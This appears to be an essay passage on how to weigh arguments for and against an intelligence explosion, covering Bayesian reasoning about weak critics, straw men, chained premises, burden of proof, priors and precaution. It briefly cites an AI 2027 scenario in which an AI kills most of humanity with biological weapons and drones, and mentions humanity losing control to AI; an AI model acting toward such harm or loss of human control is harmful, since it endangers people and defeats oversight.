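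Lukeprog had marked the page as under construction and asked for suggestions, and he later added stronger criticisms. But 8 of his 17 quotations come from a single feature, "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity". None of the thirteen criticisms is about diminishing returns, the objection that antigonus considered most important.

### When a bad argument is evidence

Refuting a critic can sometimes provide a little evidence for the claim being criticized. If capable people have looked hard for a good argument against a claim and found only bad ones, there may be no good ones to find, which is more likely if the claim is true.

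Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims are true, so each has a prior of 30 per cent. Critics attack every claim, and their best argument is bad against 80 per cent of the true claims and 50 per cent of the false ones. The best argument is therefore bad against 590 claims, of which 240 are true and 350 are false. If all we know about a claim is that the best argument against it is bad, its chance of being true is 240 out of 590, or 41 per cent.

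| What a reader learns | True claims that fit | False claims that fit | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critics' best argument is bad | 240 | 350 | 41% |
| The critics' best argument is good | 60 | 350 | 15% |
| At least one critic argued badly | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The second row follows from the same assumptions as the first. Anyone who raises the probability to 41 per cent because the best objection is bad must also lower it to 15 per cent if that objection is good.

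Sceptics can use the same reasoning against believers. If the best argument for a claim would be bad 50 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 80 per cent of the time when it is false, finding that the argument is bad lowers the claim's probability from 30 per cent to 21 per cent. If the best argument against the claim is also bad, with the same rates in reverse, and the two failures are otherwise unconnected, the effects cancel and the probability returns to 30 per cent.

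The figures of 80 and 50 per cent are only illustrations. The ratio between them determines how strong the evidence is, and it depends on how well the critics have searched for arguments. If they had hardly tried, their best argument might be bad 95 per cent of the time whether the claim was true or false, and its failure would not be evidence either way.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, found that people make this sort of allowance. They asked 95 students whether a university should accept an applicant called James to study mathematics. Some then read a reference that said only that James was punctual and did his best to look smart. When the reference came from his mathematics teacher, the students thought less of James, because the teacher would have known if he was good at mathematics and would presumably have said so. The same words from a tutor who met James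 once a term had no reliable effect.

The listener's expectations about the speaker matter too. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), 723 people judged whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more than five inches. A contestant who was known to want a particular answer could reveal one stick. Suppose he wants the judge to say "more" and shows a six-inch stick. If every whole number of inches was equally likely and he picked at random, the five sticks should average about 5.2 inches. But if he picked his longest, they should average only about 3.8, so the stick is evidence against his answer. Participants who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence moved to about 35 on a scale where 50 meant undecided. The others stayed at 50.

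The luminaries on lukeprog's page are more like the tutor than the mathematics teacher. People rarely make their strongest case in a short comment for a feature, so the weakness of these comments is hardly evidence for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad, who wrote a long paper against the singularity hypothesis, is more like the teacher. But his best arguments, diminishing returns and bottlenecks, are good reasons to expect slower progress, even though they don't settle the question, so believers can't claim the rise to 41 per cent.

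Bad reasons can also affect how much we trust the next person who makes the same claim. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* describes a hypothetical Mormon archaeologist who reports evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites. Once we know that her religion already teaches this, her word counts for less, and the probability falls back towards what it was before she spoke, but no lower. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks hope motivates believers may ignore their testimony, but can't count their hope as evidence that they are wrong. One commenter adds that if many motivated people have searched for evidence and found very little, there probably isn't much to find. Such a failed search does count against a claim, and this reasoning explains the fall from 30 per cent to 21.

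### Choosing weak opponents

Almost any disputed claim, true or false, has some critics who argue badly. The last row of the table assumes that all 1,000 claims do. A reader who looks for a bad critic will therefore always find one, which leaves the probability at 30 per cent. The increase to 41 per cent depends on having examined the best argument rather than an easier one.

The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin treat this as a kind of straw man, according to *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008). It misrepresents a whole debate rather than a single argument, and it is harder to catch because every quotation may be accurate. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a similar problem, in which a salesman must tell the truth but can leave things out. He points out that a box has a blue stamp, and that boxes containing diamonds have blue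 stamps more often than empty ones. The buyer should consider what else the salesman noticed about the box.

An exchange between Pinker and Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, illustrated the problem in the autumn of 2026. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He was right that an audience vote would have been poor evidence about AI. In the same letter, he called most AI doom scenarios preposterous, including one in which a machine turns our bodies into paperclips.

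Pinker's longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), opens with the most lurid passage of *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills most of humanity with a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He quotes it accurately, and extinction is a fair subject, since he reports that Alexander has put its probability at between one in five and one in three. But the passage comes from one ending of a very detailed story. Showing that those details are far-fetched would do little to show that the broader danger is small, and even less to show that machines won't surpass people. Pinker's opponents need to answer his more general arguments, including that intelligence is not a single quantity and that even a brilliant machine would have to learn about the world through observation and experiment.

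Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, takes them in turn. He also collects Pinker's earlier doubts about AI. By his account, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger versions of GPT would keep failing simple arithmetic puzzles, but they didn't. This is a good reason to trust Pinker's forecasts less, but he is only one critic, and Thorstad's objections don't depend on him.

Alexander's positive argument is that each generation of GPT has been more intelligent than the last, so a later one will exceed human intelligence. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says there is no compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular point. That answers anyone who is sure the ceiling is at the human level. But an unknown ceiling could still be at or below that level, so he needs a separate reason to think it is higher, such as Chalmers's point about evolution.

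Improving an argument can mislead as well. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) calls an inappropriately strengthened version of somebody's argument an "iron man". For example, a reader could replace Altman's remark that we are in the singularity with METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. That is sensible if the reader wants to learn about AI, but it doesn't show that Altman's own claim was well supported.

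### Multiplying the premises

Sceptics often list everything that would have to go right for an intelligence explosion and multiply the probabilities. Suppose the list is:

1. AI takes over most AI research.
2. Each improvement brings the next one sooner.
3. No shortage of chips, power or data stops the process early.
4. The resulting machines are far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.
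5. Those machines transform the world within a few years.

If each step has a 70 per cent chance, all five together have a chance of about 17 per cent.

The calculation is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If five events each have a 70 per cent chance on their own, the chance that all five happen can be anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent, depending on how they are connected. In this list, success at the first three steps would make the fourth much more likely, since AI would already have been improving faster and faster without running short of anything. If the first step has a 70 per cent chance and each later one has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 46 per cent. But the second step might make the third less likely, because faster progress would use up chips and power sooner.

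How people divide up the steps also matters. Splitting one step in two shouldn't change the total, because two halves at about 84 per cent each still multiply to 70. But someone who splits all five steps and still gives each one 70 per cent out of habit will get less than 3 per cent. The number of premises is therefore a poor guide to the total. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, sets out the premises that Bostrom's argument needs, and the first, that thinking minds exist, is certain and so doesn't lower the total.

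The 17 per cent also leaves out other routes to superhuman machines, such as the decades of ordinary engineering that Walsh expects. If those routes have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding when the five-step story fails, the chance of superhuman machines is at least 42 per cent.

Predictions that AI will fail can also be chains of claims. For example, a sceptic might predict that AI companies will run out of money, that progress will stall by 2028 and that no later method will revive it.

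### Who has to prove what

People on each side often say that the burden of proof lies with the other. Fisher and Severini distinguish the strong view that AI will inevitably transform society from the weak view that it is likely to. They say that the strong view carries a "formidable argumentative burden", and they are right, because its defenders have to rule out every way the change could fail to happen.

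A critic who says that an intelligence explosion will never happen has an equally heavy burden, since he has to rule out every route to one. If he claims only that nobody has shown it to be likely, he just has to find the gap in each argument. Critics sometimes argue for the weaker claim and then assert the stronger one, as Thorstad did when he called it uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. Fisher and Severini also describe strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, who think that long-range predictions about technology are meaningless or not worth making. Someone who thinks they are meaningless can't also predict that there will be no singularity, because that is a long-range prediction too.

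A burden of proof is a rule about what to do when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Courts acquit defendants whose guilt the prosecution can't prove, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go, but an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, failing to prove that the singularity will happen doesn't show that it won't, and failing to disprove it doesn't make its probability 50%.

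The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is about priors. The philosopher Dan Williams gives this as his first general reason for doubt, writing that "Crazy things rarely happen", and believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. A rough count supports him, since farming and industry are perhaps the two comparable changes of the last 10,000 years. That gives any five-year period about a one in a thousand chance of starting another. The table shows how different amounts of evidence would change that prior and two higher ones.

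| Prior | After evidence 20 times as likely if the claim is true | After evidence 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 30% | 90% | 99.8% |

Evidence that would nearly settle an ordinary question can therefore leave an extraordinary claim very improbable. But a low prior isn't a measure of how strong the evidence is, so the sceptic still has to examine it. A prior of one in a thousand is also the same for every five-year period, including those before anyone had built a computer. In 1770 the same method would have given the Industrial Revolution about one chance in two thousand of starting within five years, although it was already under way.

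A prior also applies to a specific claim. The prediction Williams describes includes a date and an enormous scale. The claim that machines will surpass people at some point this century is much weaker, so it can have a much higher prior. Sceptics shouldn't dismiss this weaker claim because the stronger one has a low prior, and believers shouldn't treat evidence for the weaker claim as proof of the stronger one.

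One of lukeprog's readers complained that a prediction decades ahead with no clear milestones is no better than a wild guess. Another reader answered with a list of milestones he would expect before human-level AI, including AI that produces original and valuable work, understands questions in ordinary language and fixes bugs in programs. All three have since arrived, which makes human-level AI a less extraordinary claim than it was in 2011. They are much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because slow, steady improvement would have reached the same milestones.

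### Right about the direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published in November 2026, Williams argues that even good sceptical arguments leave much of the believers' view intact. He divides that view into three claims: AI will automate most of the work of building AI within a few years and so speed up progress dramatically, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim is about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale.

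Williams sympathises with the sceptics but knows of no conclusive argument for their position. He thinks their arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society more gradual. In his view, the best of these arguments are not objections to the direction of change.

That fairly describes the better arguments, such as those from diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. The arguments that superhuman machines are impossible or meaningless do dispute the direction, but they are much weaker.

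But being right about the direction can be a modest achievement. Someone who predicts that the sea will rise by a hundred metres next year is right that it is rising, but nobody should act on the prediction. In this debate, the speed is often the whole question. Whether there will be an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down, so someone could accept everything Williams says about direction and still think Good was wrong.

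The lack of a decisive argument against the singularity is also little evidence that believers are right, since most predictions about 2040 lack one too, including many that contradict each other. Williams concludes only that sceptics must allow that they could be wrong. If the sceptics are right about speed and scale, people will still need to prepare for capable machines, but will have longer to do it.

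### Acting on an unproven claim

Williams thinks that this possibility should "weigh heavily on collective decision making". It can do so without proof, because a sensible decision depends on how likely an outcome is and how much it matters. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage, and a precaution that costs 20 units would halve the chance of it. If the chance is 10 per cent, the precaution prevents 50 units of damage on average and is worth buying. If the chance is 1 per cent, it prevents only 5 and is not. The precaution breaks even at 4 per cent. Its supporters have to give reasons for thinking that the chance is higher than that, but they don't have to show that the catastrophe is coming.

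Idle Words describes how scientists made such a decision before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen atoms that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, which might have kept the reaction going. The physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and decided that the margin of safety was satisfactory, rather than dismissing the idea because nobody had proved it or cancelling the test just because everyone on Earth was at stake.

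They could trust the calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody knows of comparable laws for AI research, and published estimates differ on whether a fully automated loop would speed up or fade. A calculation about AI would therefore deserve less trust, whether it was reassuring or alarming. That makes it more important to keep measuring how much AI contributes to its own development.

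Huge stakes can tempt people to do without evidence. In the comments on lukeprog's page, MileyCyrus called the case for urgent work on AI safety "just another Pascal's mugging". In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little you believe him, he can keep raising the reward until the tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to outweigh the certain loss of your money. If that were a good reason to hand over your wallet, anyone could get it by promising a large enough reward.

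The mugging comparison is fair to someone who says that extinction would be so terrible that even a one in a trillion chance justifies any sacrifice, but not to someone who gives reasons for a 10 per cent chance. MileyCyrus reasonably asked for more evidence, but calling the argument a mugging assumes that the probability is tiny, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

We also can't decide which way to act from the size of the stakes alone. I. J. Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, while many people now think it may depend on building one later or not at all. If the threat of extinction were enough to justify a policy, it would justify both hurrying and slowing down. To choose between them, we need evidence about which danger is greater. Treating the claim as proven can also do harm. Fisher and Severini point out that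 people who think AI is certain to transform the world feel pressure to get there first, and such a race could make the danger worse.

Some precautions don't depend on settling the argument. Independent testing of what AI companies' unreleased models can do, for example, would be useful whether progress is about to accelerate sharply or continues at its present pace. Vladimir Nesov, another of lukeprog's readers, complained that people too often present the intelligence explosion as the reason to work on giving machines human values. He expected an explosion himself, but thought humanity could lose control of its future just as permanently through slower changes.
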